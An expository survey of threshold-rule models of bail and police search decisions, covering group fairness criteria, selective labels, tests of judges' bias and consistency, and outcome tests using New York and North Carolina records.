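# Threshold rules as a model of biased human decisions, and the fairness criteria they can satisfy

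## Risk scores, thresholds and group fairness criteria

Judges, police officers and lenders often decide how to treat a person based on a forecast. Economists and computer scientists model such decisions with a threshold rule, in which the decision maker estimates the probability of a bad outcome and imposes a burden, such as jail or a search, on everyone whose probability reaches some cut-off. In this model, a decision maker is biased if the cut-off depends on a person's group, such as their race. Researchers use the model to look for discrimination in court and police records, and to work out what happens when a decision maker has to satisfy a group fairness criterion, which requires treating groups equally by some statistical measure.

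Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, point out that by law this decision rests on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released, not on guilt. If a judge puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 30% and jails anyone at 25% or above, the defendant goes to jail. A more lenient judge with the same estimate but a cut-off of 40% would send the defendant home.

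The decision to frisk someone fits the same description. Police officers in the United States may stop a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may then pat down the person's outer clothing if they believe he or she has a weapon. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), which analyzes New York's stop-and-frisk records, concentrates on the frisk because it has a clear purpose and a clear result, which is whether the officer finds a weapon. An officer who frisks everyone with at least a 5% chance of carrying a weapon applies a threshold of 5%.

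### Risk and the decision rule

Write X for everything the decision maker can observe about a person, including the person's group g. Write Y = 1 if the bad outcome is true of the person (they would reoffend if released, or they are carrying a weapon) and Y = 0 if not. The judge does not know Y at the hearing. The person's risk is

p = Pr(Y = 1 | X),

which is the share of people with the same observable attributes who would reoffend. Risk in this sense is relative to information. Two defendants who look identical to the judge have the same risk, even if one of them will stay out of trouble and the other will not.

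A decision rule d maps X to a decision, where d(X) = 1 is the burdensome one (detain, search) and d(X) = 0 is the lenient one. A threshold rule sets d(X) = 1 when p ≥ t and d(X) = 0 otherwise. It can use a common threshold, with the same t for everyone, or group thresholds, with a separate t for each group g.

In practice a judge does not know p, but may have a risk score s(X), an estimate of risk that usually comes from a statistical model. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, rates defendants from 1 to 10. Such scores can differ systematically from the true risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) compared COMPAS scores with later reoffending in Broward County, Florida, and found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Sex is not an input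 to the score, and women reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories. A judge who applied the same score threshold to everyone would therefore jail women at a lower actual risk than men.

The last component is the risk distribution, which describes how risk varies among the members of a group. Its average is the group's base rate, the share of members with the bad outcome. For a given threshold, the distribution also determines the rates that appear in the records. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain this for searches of drivers in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. The share of a group that officers search is the share of its distribution above the threshold, and the share of searches that turn up contraband is the average risk among the drivers searched.

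### The threshold that maximizes utility

Why should a decision maker use a threshold at all? Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, answer with a utility function for bail. Let c, a number between 0 and 1, be the cost of one detention in units of crime prevented. The utility of a rule is the crime it prevents minus the cost of the detentions:

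u(d, c) = E[Y d(X) − c d(X)] = E[d(X)(p − c)].

The second form follows by averaging over people with the same X, which replaces Y by p. From there the best rule takes two lines:

1. Detaining a person with risk p adds p − c to the total, and releasing that person adds 0.
2. So utility is highest when the judge detains everyone with p − c ≥ 0 and nobody else, that is, exactly when p ≥ c.

Jailing a defendant with risk p gains p − c, so the choice makes no difference when p = c. With c = 0.25, jailing a defendant whose risk is 0.40 gains 0.15, and jailing one whose risk is 0.10 loses 0.15. The defendant's group may help to estimate p, but once p is known, the group does not affect the decision. The best unconstrained rule therefore uses the same threshold for every group.

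Corbett-Davies and Goel reach the same place from a more general starting point. Give each kind of right decision a benefit b and each kind of wrong decision a cost k, with the first subscript for the decision and the second for the outcome. Detention is then the better choice when

p ≥ (b₀₀ + k₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + k₀₁ + k₁₀).

The bail calculation includes only the cost of a detention and the value of a crime prevented. Jailing someone who would have reoffended is worth the value of the crime prevented minus the cost of the detention. Jailing anyone else incurs only the cost, and releasing someone counts as zero whether or not they reoffend. The threshold therefore simplifies to the cost of a detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice what a detention costs, the threshold is 50%.

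This analysis relies on strong simplifying assumptions, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge: every violent crime does the same harm, every detention does the same harm, and only immediate effects count. In reality, jailing a woman who is the sole caretaker of her children does more harm than jailing someone without children. The assumption about detention matters most for the study of bias, because if detention did more harm in one group than in another, the best threshold would be higher for that group, and a judge who used group thresholds might be weighing the harms correctly. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this as a possible justification for different thresholds.

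With equal costs, though, the result defines a double standard precisely. A judge who jails members of one group from 20% risk and members of another from 30% cannot be maximizing u for any single value of c. She is giving up some safety or some people's liberty to treat the groups differently. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose book *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) described decision makers who act as if they had a "taste" for discrimination, such as an employer who forgoes profit by turning away exceptionally qualified minority applicants. Economists contrast this with statistical discrimination, where the decision maker uses group membership because it helps to predict, as when car insurers charge men more because men have more accidents. In the threshold model, statistical discrimination affects p, while taste-based discrimination affects t. Becker's concept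 also covers an employer who undervalues minority workers out of ignorance, so a gap between thresholds does not prove intent.

Researchers in fair machine learning took up thresholds in 2016 and 2017. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to use an existing score, such as a credit score, to satisfy a fairness criterion by setting a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied the approach to bail decisions the following year. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, estimated the thresholds behind police decisions to frisk people in New York. The field's standard tool for equalizing rates across racial groups, a threshold that differs by race, is therefore also the definition of bias in the tradition that follows Becker.

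### The group fairness criteria

An invented example helps to keep the criteria apart. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, made up counts for 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole, along with an algorithm's predictions of who would fail. Moved to bail, with detention for everyone whom the algorithm expects to fail, the counts are these:

| | Women | Men |
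|---|---|---|
| Detained, would reoffend | 300 | 600 |
| Detained, would not reoffend | 200 | 200 |
| Released, would reoffend | 200 | 400 |
| Released, would not reoffend | 300 | 300 |

The groups differ only in that the men include twice as many people who would reoffend. The algorithm sorts them in the same proportions as it sorts the women.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the same share of each group to receive the burdensome decision:

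Pr(d = 1 | g) is the same for every g.

For bail, statistical parity means equal detention rates. In the example, judges come close to satisfying it, detaining 50% of the women and 53% of the men. The criterion does not depend on outcomes, and Berk and colleagues warn that a court could satisfy it by detaining women who pose no threat, just to match the rate for men.

Conditional statistical parity makes the same comparison among people who are alike on a few factors that count as legitimate grounds for the decision. Writing ℓ(X) for those factors,

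Pr(d = 1 | ℓ(X), g) = Pr(d = 1 | ℓ(X)).

If the number of prior convictions is the only legitimate factor in ℓ, black and white defendants with the same number of convictions must face the same detention rate. If ℓ includes everything observable, the criterion rules nothing out.

The next two criteria look at people according to what they would do. The false positive rate, Pr(d = 1 | Y = 0, g), is the share detained among those who would not reoffend. The true positive rate, Pr(d = 1 | Y = 1, g), is the share detained among those who would. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups:

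Pr(d = 1 | Y = y, g) is the same for every g, for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The example passes, with a false positive rate of 40% and a true positive rate of 60% for women and men alike. Equal opportunity is a weaker demand. It requires only that people who deserve the good decision get it at the same rate in every group, which in bail is a matter of release among those who would not reoffend:

Pr(d = 0 | Y = 0, g) is the same for every g.

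Here that rate is 60% in both groups.

Predictive parity turns the question around and starts from the decision:

For each decision d, 0 or 1, Pr(Y = 1 | d, g) is the same for every group g.

Predictive parity requires that the same share of each group would have reoffended among the detained, and likewise among the released. The example meets neither condition. Among the detained, 60% of the women and 75% of the men would have reoffended. Among the released, the shares are 40% and 57%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applies the term only to the comparison among people whom a tool rates high-risk. Berk and colleagues require both conditions and call this "conditional use accuracy equality". Outcome tests for discrimination also compare how often decisions prove right in each group.

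Calibration applies to scores, where the other criteria apply to decisions:

Pr(Y = 1 | s(X), g) = Pr(Y = 1 | s(X)).

One fairness criterion requires that people with the same score have the bad outcome equally often, whatever their group. COMPAS does well on this for race. Among Broward County defendants with a score of seven, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of white and 61% of black defendants went on to reoffend. It does badly for sex, since men and women with that score reoffended at different rates. The criterion is quite weak. If p is a person's probability of the bad outcome, a score of 1 − p would satisfy it, even though that score ranks the safest people as the most dangerous. Some authors therefore add that the score must equal the observed rate, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.

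Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can violate predictive parity at a given cut-off, though some papers use the names "calibration" and "predictive parity" interchangeably. Suppose judges detain everyone with a risk of 0.5 or above. In one group, all the detained have a risk of 0.6, while in another, half have a risk of 0.6 and half 0.8. A given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in both groups, but 60% of the detained would reoffend in the first group and 70% in the second.

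The two sides in the public dispute over COMPAS checked different fairness criteria. ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's reanalysis confirmed both findings. Which criteria a single rule can satisfy together is a mathematical question.

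### What equal opportunity means in bail

"Equal opportunity" is the easiest of these names to misread, because its formula depends on how outcomes and decisions are labeled. Hardt and colleagues had loans in mind, so their Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, repaying the loan, and their decision 1 is granting it. Both labels are the reverse of the bail convention. In their notation, equal opportunity means equal true positive rates, so people who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group.

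In bail, the good decision is release, and the defendants who deserve it are those who would not reoffend. Their release rate is 1 − Pr(d = 1 | Y = 0, g), or one minus the false positive rate. Equal opportunity in bail therefore means equal false positive rates, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues call predictive equality. Berk and colleagues also interpret the criterion as applying to those who did not reoffend. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, reach the same result by flipping the labels, so that Y = 1 can stand for "will not reoffend" and the original formula still applies.

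Other papers keep the formula without flipping anything. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, define equal opportunity as equal true positive rates and describe Y = 1 only as a "positive outcome", which is recidivism in their illustration of calibration. Taken literally, this definition would require judges to detain the same share of would-be reoffenders in each group, which is different from requiring equal false positive rates. In a second version of Berk and colleagues' example, the algorithm catches 800 of the 1,000 men who would fail, and its predictions for the men who would succeed are unchanged. The false positive rate is still 40% for both sexes, so equal opportunity holds in the bail sense, but the literal version fails because the true positive rate is now 80% for men and 60% for women.

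The 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues attributes to Hardt and his co-authors a criterion of equal true positive rates, while the 2018 review by Corbett-Davies and Goel describes the same criterion as equal false positive rates. Both descriptions are defensible, given how each paper labels outcomes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) ties each name to a fixed formula and tells users to choose between the criteria by what the label means. It recommends equal opportunity where Y = 1 is desirable, as in hiring, and predictive equality for risk assessment. For bail, this advice leads to equal false positive rates, as in the 2018 review, but calls the criterion predictive equality instead of equal opportunity.

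The rate that equal opportunity equalizes also depends on how a prediction of reoffending is used, since the decision may be a benefit. *Case Study* (2020) describes a program that predicts repeat misdemeanors in order to offer people social services. In that program, the people who would reoffend are the ones with a claim to the services, so equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. With any paper, it is safest to check whose treatment the rate measures.

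### Selective labels

Several of these criteria refer to Y, but courts know Y for only some defendants. If a judge releases a man and he reoffends, the records may show it, but if she jails him, nobody learns what he would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this difficulty, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes can be observed. Kleinberg and colleagues had data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, but could observe outcomes only for those whom judges had released.

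*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020. Of the cases in which the judge denied bail, 0.01% ended in a failure to appear, typically because the defendant had escaped or died. The other defendants came to court because they were in jail. A model trained on these records without correction would rate the defendants judges worried about most as the most reliable.

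In the example with 1,000 women, a real court would know that it had detained 500 of them and that, of the 500 released, 200 reoffended and 300 did not. It would not know how many of the detained women would have reoffended, so it could not calculate the false positive rate. The rate would be zero if all 500 would have reoffended, and 62.5% (500 out of 800) if none would have. For the men, the same reasoning gives a range from zero to 73%. The true rate is 40% in both groups, but the records are also consistent with a large gap in either direction. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use outcomes.

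Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people in jail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that one can get a single answer if people with missing outcomes are no different from others with the same recorded attributes. This assumption fails when judges react to something relevant that isn't in the file. Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling the missing outcomes, including assuming that every detainee would have appeared in court, assuming that every detainee would have fled, and borrowing outcomes from similar defendants who got bail. None of the assumptions can be checked against the data, and switching between them sometimes changed the predictions more than switching models did.

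Ignoring the gap can also undo a fairness adjustment. Kallus and Zhou simulated a lender with past data only on approved loans. When earlier lenders have screened a disadvantaged group more harshly, its approved members are safer borrowers than the group's applicants as a whole. In the simulation, cut-offs that equalized opportunity among past borrowers were too strict for the disadvantaged group when the lender applied them to all applicants.

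An officer learns whether someone has a weapon only by frisking them, so police records give the rate of finds among people searched but don't show how many of the others were armed. Bail leaves the opposite gap, because court records give the rate of reoffending only among people released. Each of these two rates supplies one half of predictive parity.

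## Writing a biased decision maker as a threshold rule

If every detention does the same harm, the best rule for bail is a single threshold equal to c. Real judges have thresholds of their own, and Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making*, use this fact to describe biased ones. They wanted to choose which judge should hear which case, and for that they needed a compact description of how each judge behaves. In their model, judge v has one number for each group z (the group that earlier formulas call g) and detains a defendant whose risk reaches it:

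d_v(X) = 1 if p ≥ θ(v, z), and 0 otherwise.

With two groups, a judge's decision rule consists of two thresholds, one for each group. If she is more lenient toward white defendants than black defendants, her threshold for white defendants is higher. A judge who follows the best rule has θ(v, z) = c for both groups.

### Severity and group bias

A judge can depart from the best rule by being too strict or too lenient with everyone, or by treating the groups differently. The table shows how four invented judges would decide the same six cases. Three defendants come from group A and three from group B, and each defendant in group A has the same risk as one in group B.

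| Judge | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | A, 15% risk | A, 30% risk | A, 50% risk | B, 15% risk | B, 30% risk | B, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis | 20% | 20% | release | detain | detain | release | detain | detain |
| Ford | 40% | 40% | release | release | detain | release | release | detain |
| Grant | 40% | 20% | release | release | detain | release | detain | detain |
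| Hale | 20% | 10% | release | detain | detain | detain | detain | detain |

Ellis jails twice as many people as Ford, but neither is biased. Grant has Ford's threshold for group A and Ellis's for group B, so she treats the two defendants with a 30% risk differently. Hale is strict with everyone and even stricter with group B. A group A defendant with a 30% risk would do better before Ford than before Hale, even though Hale favors group A.

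A gap between thresholds affects only the people whose risk lies inside it. Grant's bias makes no difference to the defendants at 15% or 50%. A judge with thresholds of 45% and 35% would decide these six cases as Ford does, so nobody could detect her bias from them. How much a given gap harms a group therefore depends on the group's risk distribution.

It is less obvious how to compare the bias of two judges. Grant's thresholds for the two groups are 20 points apart and Hale's are 10 points apart, so Grant is more biased in absolute terms. But each threshold also implies a value of c, the cost of a detention. Grant's thresholds imply 0.4 for group A and 0.2 for group B, while Hale's imply 0.2 and 0.1. Both judges act as if detaining a member of group A were twice as costly as detaining a member of group B, so they are equally biased in relative terms.

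A biased decision maker can also achieve higher utility than an unbiased one. With c = 0.25, the best rule jails the four defendants at 30% and 50%. Ellis does this and achieves a total utility of 0.60. Grant gets 0.55, and Ford and Hale get 0.50 each. Grant does better than Ford because Ford's leniency toward both groups loses more utility than Grant's leniency toward one.

### What the model assumes

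Valera and colleagues assume that every judge knows each defendant's true risk p. All judges therefore predict equally well, and two who disagree about a defendant differ only in how much risk they find acceptable. The thresholds stay fixed over time, so judges neither learn from their cases nor become more cautious. The rule also allows no random error, since a judge always makes the same decision for defendants with the same risk in the same group. Valera and colleagues write that allowing for different prediction abilities would be interesting but raises several hard problems, which they leave to future work.

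These assumptions imply that judges can be ranked by strictness within each group. If Ford would jail a member of group B, so would the other three judges. The ranking can differ between groups. For example, a judge with a threshold of 30% for everyone is stricter than Grant toward group A and more lenient toward group B. Each judge must also be consistent within each group. If she releases one member of group B at 40% and jails another at 35%, no value of θ describes her decisions.

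Some very consistent judges would fail this requirement. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of misdemeanor bail decisions, cites research on British courts in which judges appeared to rely on a few cues, always in the same order. Such a judge might jail everyone who has missed a court date before and consider the charge only for everyone else. Even if she followed this rule perfectly, she would jail some people at 20% risk and release others at 35%. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and artificial intelligence, points out that simple rules like hers can be surprisingly accurate, so the threshold model may still approximate her decisions well.

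### Biases that the model captures or disguises

The model captures any bias that leads a judge to jail members of one group at a lower risk than members of the other. The judge may have Becker's taste for discrimination, or may feel no dislike for group B but give members of group A the benefit of the doubt, and both kinds of judge can have the same pair of thresholds.

Wrong beliefs can produce that pair too. Consider a judge who wants to treat everyone alike and jails anyone whose risk she puts at 30% or more. She estimates risk correctly for group A but overestimates it by 10 percentage points for group B. For a member of group B with true risk p, she detains when

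p + 0.10 ≥ 0.30, that is, when p ≥ 0.20.

If a member of group B has a true risk of 25%, the judge estimates it at 35% and jails them, but she releases a member of group A with the same true risk. In every case, she makes the same decision as a judge who estimates risk correctly but uses thresholds of 30% for group A and 20% for group B. In general, a judge with an intended threshold t who overestimates a group's risk by b behaves as if her threshold for that group were t − b.

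The error need not be a fixed amount. If she estimated everyone in group B at twice their true risk, her threshold for the group would look like 15%. Any error that keeps a group's members in the right order of risk also moves the apparent threshold. Errors can also hide a preference. A judge who intends to be lenient with group B by using a threshold of 40%, but overestimates its members' risk by 10 points, will look as if she applied a 30% threshold to everyone.

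How a court should respond to a judge's bias depends on its source. Accurate risk estimates would correct a judge who overestimates group B's risk, provided she believed them, but they would not change the decisions of a judge who knows the risks and is harsher on group B anyway.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out the conditions under which researchers can detect mistaken predictions from a record of decisions. He shows that they cannot if a judge's preferences may depend on every characteristic of a defendant, because any pattern of decisions is then consistent with accurate predictions under some set of preferences. The same is true if the unseen outcomes of jailed defendants could take any value.

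Random errors are harder to fit into the model than steady ones. Suppose a judge has a threshold of 30% for everyone, but misreads the risk of each member of group B by 15 points, upward or downward with equal chance. The group has 100 members with a risk of 20% and 20 with a risk of 40%. She would jail 20 people if she read the risks correctly, but with these errors she jails half of each set, or 60 people. An analyst who assumed that she knew the true risks would conclude from her detention rate that her threshold for group B was well below 30%. If 100 members had a risk of 40% and 20 had a risk of 20%, the same errors would reduce the number jailed from 100 to 60, and she would look lenient. Economists say that such a judge has a less precise signal of risk for one group. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) takes this difference into account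 in New York.

Another problem is that judges know things that analysts do not. Valera and colleagues suggest approximating p with a machine learning model trained on past cases, but such a model can use only what the case files contain. A judge may also learn in court that a defendant's sister has offered to drive him to his hearings, and release him for that reason. If such reassuring facts come up more often for group A, the judge will seem to tolerate more risk from group A than from group B, even if she assesses risk using everything she knows and applies the same threshold to both groups.

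A judge may also care about something other than the outcome in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges may care about violent crime or racial inequity when an algorithm predicts something else. If two groups are equally likely to miss court but one faces more charges of violence, a judge who worries about violence will jail members of that group at a lower risk of missing court. An analyst who measures risk by missed court dates will then find that the judge uses different thresholds for the two groups, although she may use a single threshold for the outcome she cares about.

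### Testing the model on New York judges

A threshold rule can still describe what judges do if their errors only shift the cut-off, but not if they rank defendants in the wrong order, jailing safer people and releasing riskier ones from the same group. Researchers have looked for such ranking errors in New York City's bail records.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine learning model to predict what defendants would do if released and compared its ranking with the judges' decisions. The city's courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Lenient judges therefore release some people similar to those strict judges would jail, and the researchers used records of how these people behaved to estimate what jailed defendants would have done.

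In the version published in 2018, a simulated policy based on the algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail. Another policy based on the same predictions reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the city could have achieved these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

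These results show that the court system as a whole was far from the best threshold rule. They don't show how much of the shortfall came from bad predictions, because judges who predict perfectly but use different thresholds would also fall short as a group. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with a risk of 25% and 100 with a risk of 35%. One has a threshold of 20% and jails all 200. The other has a threshold of 40% and releases all 200, of whom 60 reoffend. If both used a threshold of 30%, they would still jail 200 people in total, but these would be the 200 at 35%. They would release the 200 at 25%, of whom 50 would reoffend, so crime would fall by a sixth without either judge getting better at predicting it.

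Rambachan makes a similar objection. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with the combined decisions of all the judges, so to draw conclusions about how judges decide, they have to assume that every judge has the same preferences, that these preferences do not vary with the defendant, and that private information does not vary across judges. The model of Valera and colleagues violates the first assumption by design.

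Rambachan instead tests each judge separately. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, apply the method to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Together these judges decided 243,118 cases, and each heard at least 5,000. The main outcome is whether a defendant fails to appear in court, which is what New York judges were supposed to predict. In terms of thresholds, the test works like this for one judge and one group:

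1. A statistical model, trained on defendants whom other judges released, predicts each defendant's risk from the court file. The researchers use it to sort the judge's cases into ten bands, from safest to riskiest.
2. Everyone she releases should have a risk below θ. In every band, the share of released defendants who miss court should therefore be below θ as well.
3. Everyone she jails should have a risk of at least θ, so their rate of missing court would also have been at least θ in every band. Nobody observes this rate, but the cases of more lenient judges put an upper limit on it.
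4. If the released defendants in one band miss court more often than the jailed defendants in another band possibly could have, no value of θ fits the judge.

An invented case shows how the upper limit works. In the safest band, lenient judges release 95% of defendants, and 8% of all defendants in the band are released and miss court. Even if the remaining 5% would all have missed court, the total for the band could not exceed 13%. A stricter judge, who sees similar defendants because cases are assigned randomly, releases 70% of the band, and 5% of all her defendants in the band are released and miss court. The 30% she jails can account for at most 8 of the 13 percentage points, so at most 27% of them would have missed court. Now suppose 45% of the people she releases from the riskiest band miss court. Her threshold would have to be above 45% to explain those releases and no higher than 27%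 to explain the detentions.

This procedure allows for private information. Whatever the judge learned in the courtroom, the people she jailed should have been riskier on average than the people she released, in any pair of bands. The researchers do have to decide which characteristics may affect her preferences, and they tried four possibilities:

| What the judge's preferences may depend on | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
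|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction accounts for the possibility that a few of the 25 judges fail by chance. The headline result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the lowest corrected figure.

The row for race is the most informative one for the threshold model. It uses one threshold for white defendants and another for black defendants for each judge, as Valera and colleagues do, and six of the 25 judges do not fit. This is no better than the result with a single threshold, so adding a second threshold for race does not appear to fix whatever is wrong with the single-threshold description of these judges.

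These figures are lower bounds, since a judge passes whenever the data are consistent with some threshold. They also depend on which outcomes are counted. At least 64% of the judges failed when Rambachan and Ludwig counted rearrest as well as failure to appear. The figure was again at least 20% when they allowed judges to weigh failure to appear, non-violent crime and violent crime separately.

A judge could also fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk, because the test depends on the assumption that the characteristics left out of her preferences affect only her predictions. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which are missing from the records. If some family situation made defendants more likely to miss court and also made the judge more reluctant to jail them, she might knowingly release risky people, and the researchers would count this as a mistake.

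The largest violations all involved defendants in the two safest or the two riskiest bands, and every judge passed when the researchers tested only the six bands in between. Judges responded too little to the difference between very safe and very risky files. A single threshold fails to describe a judge who gives the file too little weight relative to whatever else influences her, because her effective threshold is then higher for people with risky files than for people with safe ones. It would still describe a judge who only compressed everyone's risk toward the middle, since she would still rank people correctly.

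If one group has riskier files than another, a judge who reacts too little to the files will apply a higher effective threshold to that group on average, and an analyst who fits one threshold per group may mistake this for favoritism. When preferences could depend on race and age, three-quarters of the judges who failed the test before the correction had their largest violation in cases with black defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore treat the threshold they infer for such judges as a mixture of preferences and incorrect beliefs.

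For the median judge who failed before the correction, avoiding these mistakes would have been worth about as much as a drop of ten percentage points in the share of released defendants who miss court. This estimate allows preferences to depend on race and age. Even so, judges seem to know something useful. Rambachan estimated that automating all of these judges' decisions could reduce worst-case welfare by up to 25%, depending on how society weighs missed court dates against detention. Rambachan also estimated that automating decisions only where the mistakes occur, for the safest and riskiest defendants, would never do worse than the judges and could improve worst-case welfare by up to 20%. All of this evidence predates New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges may set bail.

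### Differences in skill and consistency

The tests on individual judges examine whether each has a threshold at all. Valera and colleagues also assume that judges predict equally well, but recent research from a different city contradicts this.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation before deciding and may override it. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

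A judge might overrule the algorithm because she accepts more or less risk than it does, or because she disagrees with its predictions. Angelova and colleagues separate these reasons by comparing misconduct among the defendants she releases with misconduct among those the algorithm would release if it released as many people. They reason that the two rates would be the same if she differed from the algorithm only in how much risk she accepts. If she disagrees with its predictions, her rate will be lower or higher, depending on who predicts better. Judges who knew the true risk, as in the model of Valera and colleagues, should generally match or beat the algorithm, since they see everything it sees and more.

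Yet only 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The overrides of the other 90% raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides no better than random. Unequal thresholds for different groups could in principle explain some of the losses, but Angelova and colleagues found similar results within subgroups defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge.

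The skilled judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, so a judge's strictness is a poor guide to how well she predicts. A fuller description of a judge would need at least one number besides her thresholds.

The less skilled judges' thresholds do not seem to stay fixed either. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably change as a result. They also gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address. In a survey, they placed far more importance than the skilled judges on demographic factors such as race. The skilled judges paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. A low apparent threshold for one race may therefore partly reflect poor use of information, as in the example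 of the judge who overestimates a group's risk.

The most direct way to check whether judges can be ranked by strictness is to have many of them decide the same case. Courts seldom do this at bail hearings, but appeals courts often have panels of judges vote on the same facts. In *Monotonicity among Judges*, Sigstad used such panels to study how often a judge who is stricter overall is the more lenient one in a particular case. The data cover more than 2,900 cases from five courts, including the US Supreme Court and an appeals court in São Paulo, according to a summary by BI Norwegian Business School (2026).

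The school describes the results as a "green light" for studies that use the random assignment of judges to measure the effects of court decisions. The results are reassuring for methods that need the ordering to hold well enough on average. They give weaker support to the threshold model, in which a stricter judge must be at least as strict in every case within a group. Judges on a panel also discuss their cases, which may make them agree more than they would alone. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs* is a registered experiment that avoids this problem by having up to 250 Polish prosecutors independently recommend sentences for the same set of criminal cases.

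## Inferring thresholds from police stop and search records

Police departments usually record whom officers stopped, whom they searched, and what they found. They do not record how likely an officer thought it was that a driver had drugs in the car, so researchers infer search thresholds from two rates. A group's search rate is the share of its stopped members whom officers search, Pr(d = 1 | g). Its hit rate is the share of those searches that find contraband, Pr(Y = 1 | d = 1, g).

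### The benchmark test and the outcome test

The benchmark test compares search rates. If officers search 5% of the Black drivers they stop and 3% of the white drivers, the test points to discrimination against Black drivers. But a common threshold can also produce different search rates if the two groups have different risk distributions. Analysts can restrict the comparison to drivers with similar recorded characteristics, but an officer may react to things that aren't recorded, such as evasive answers.

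Adjusting for more factors can also hide discrimination. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) imagine officers who apply a lower threshold in neighborhoods with many minority residents but treat everyone within a neighborhood alike. An analyst who compares people only within neighborhoods would find no discrimination.

Becker proposed the outcome test for analysts who don't know what evidence officers had. It compares hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband. If officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, those searches should find contraband less often.

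*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* applies both tests to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina, from 2009 to 2014:

| Driver's race | Stops (millions) | Search rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.23 | 3.1% | 32% |
| Black | 1.81 | 5.4% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 0.38 | 4.1% | 19% |
| Asian | 0.07 | 1.7% | 26% |

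Both tests suggest discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers. The tests conflict for Asian drivers, because officers search them less often than white drivers but also find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The tests also often conflict within individual departments. In 57 of the 100 departments, both tests suggested discrimination against Black drivers. In 42 the tests conflicted, and in one both suggested discrimination against white drivers.

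### Infra-marginality

A threshold is the risk at which a person is just likely enough to be carrying contraband for an officer to search them, which makes that person the marginal case. A hit rate is the average over everyone searched, including people any officer would search. Hit rates can therefore differ between groups even when the threshold is the same, a problem known as infra-marginality.

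Gaebler and Goel illustrate it with loans, where the labels are reversed, so Y = 1 means the borrower repays and d = 1 means the bank grants the loan. Their bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, regardless of group. Yet 71% of borrowers repay in one group and 64% in the other, because borrowers in the first group tend to be further above the cut-off. Someone applying the outcome test would conclude that the bank had set a stricter standard for the group with the 71% rate.

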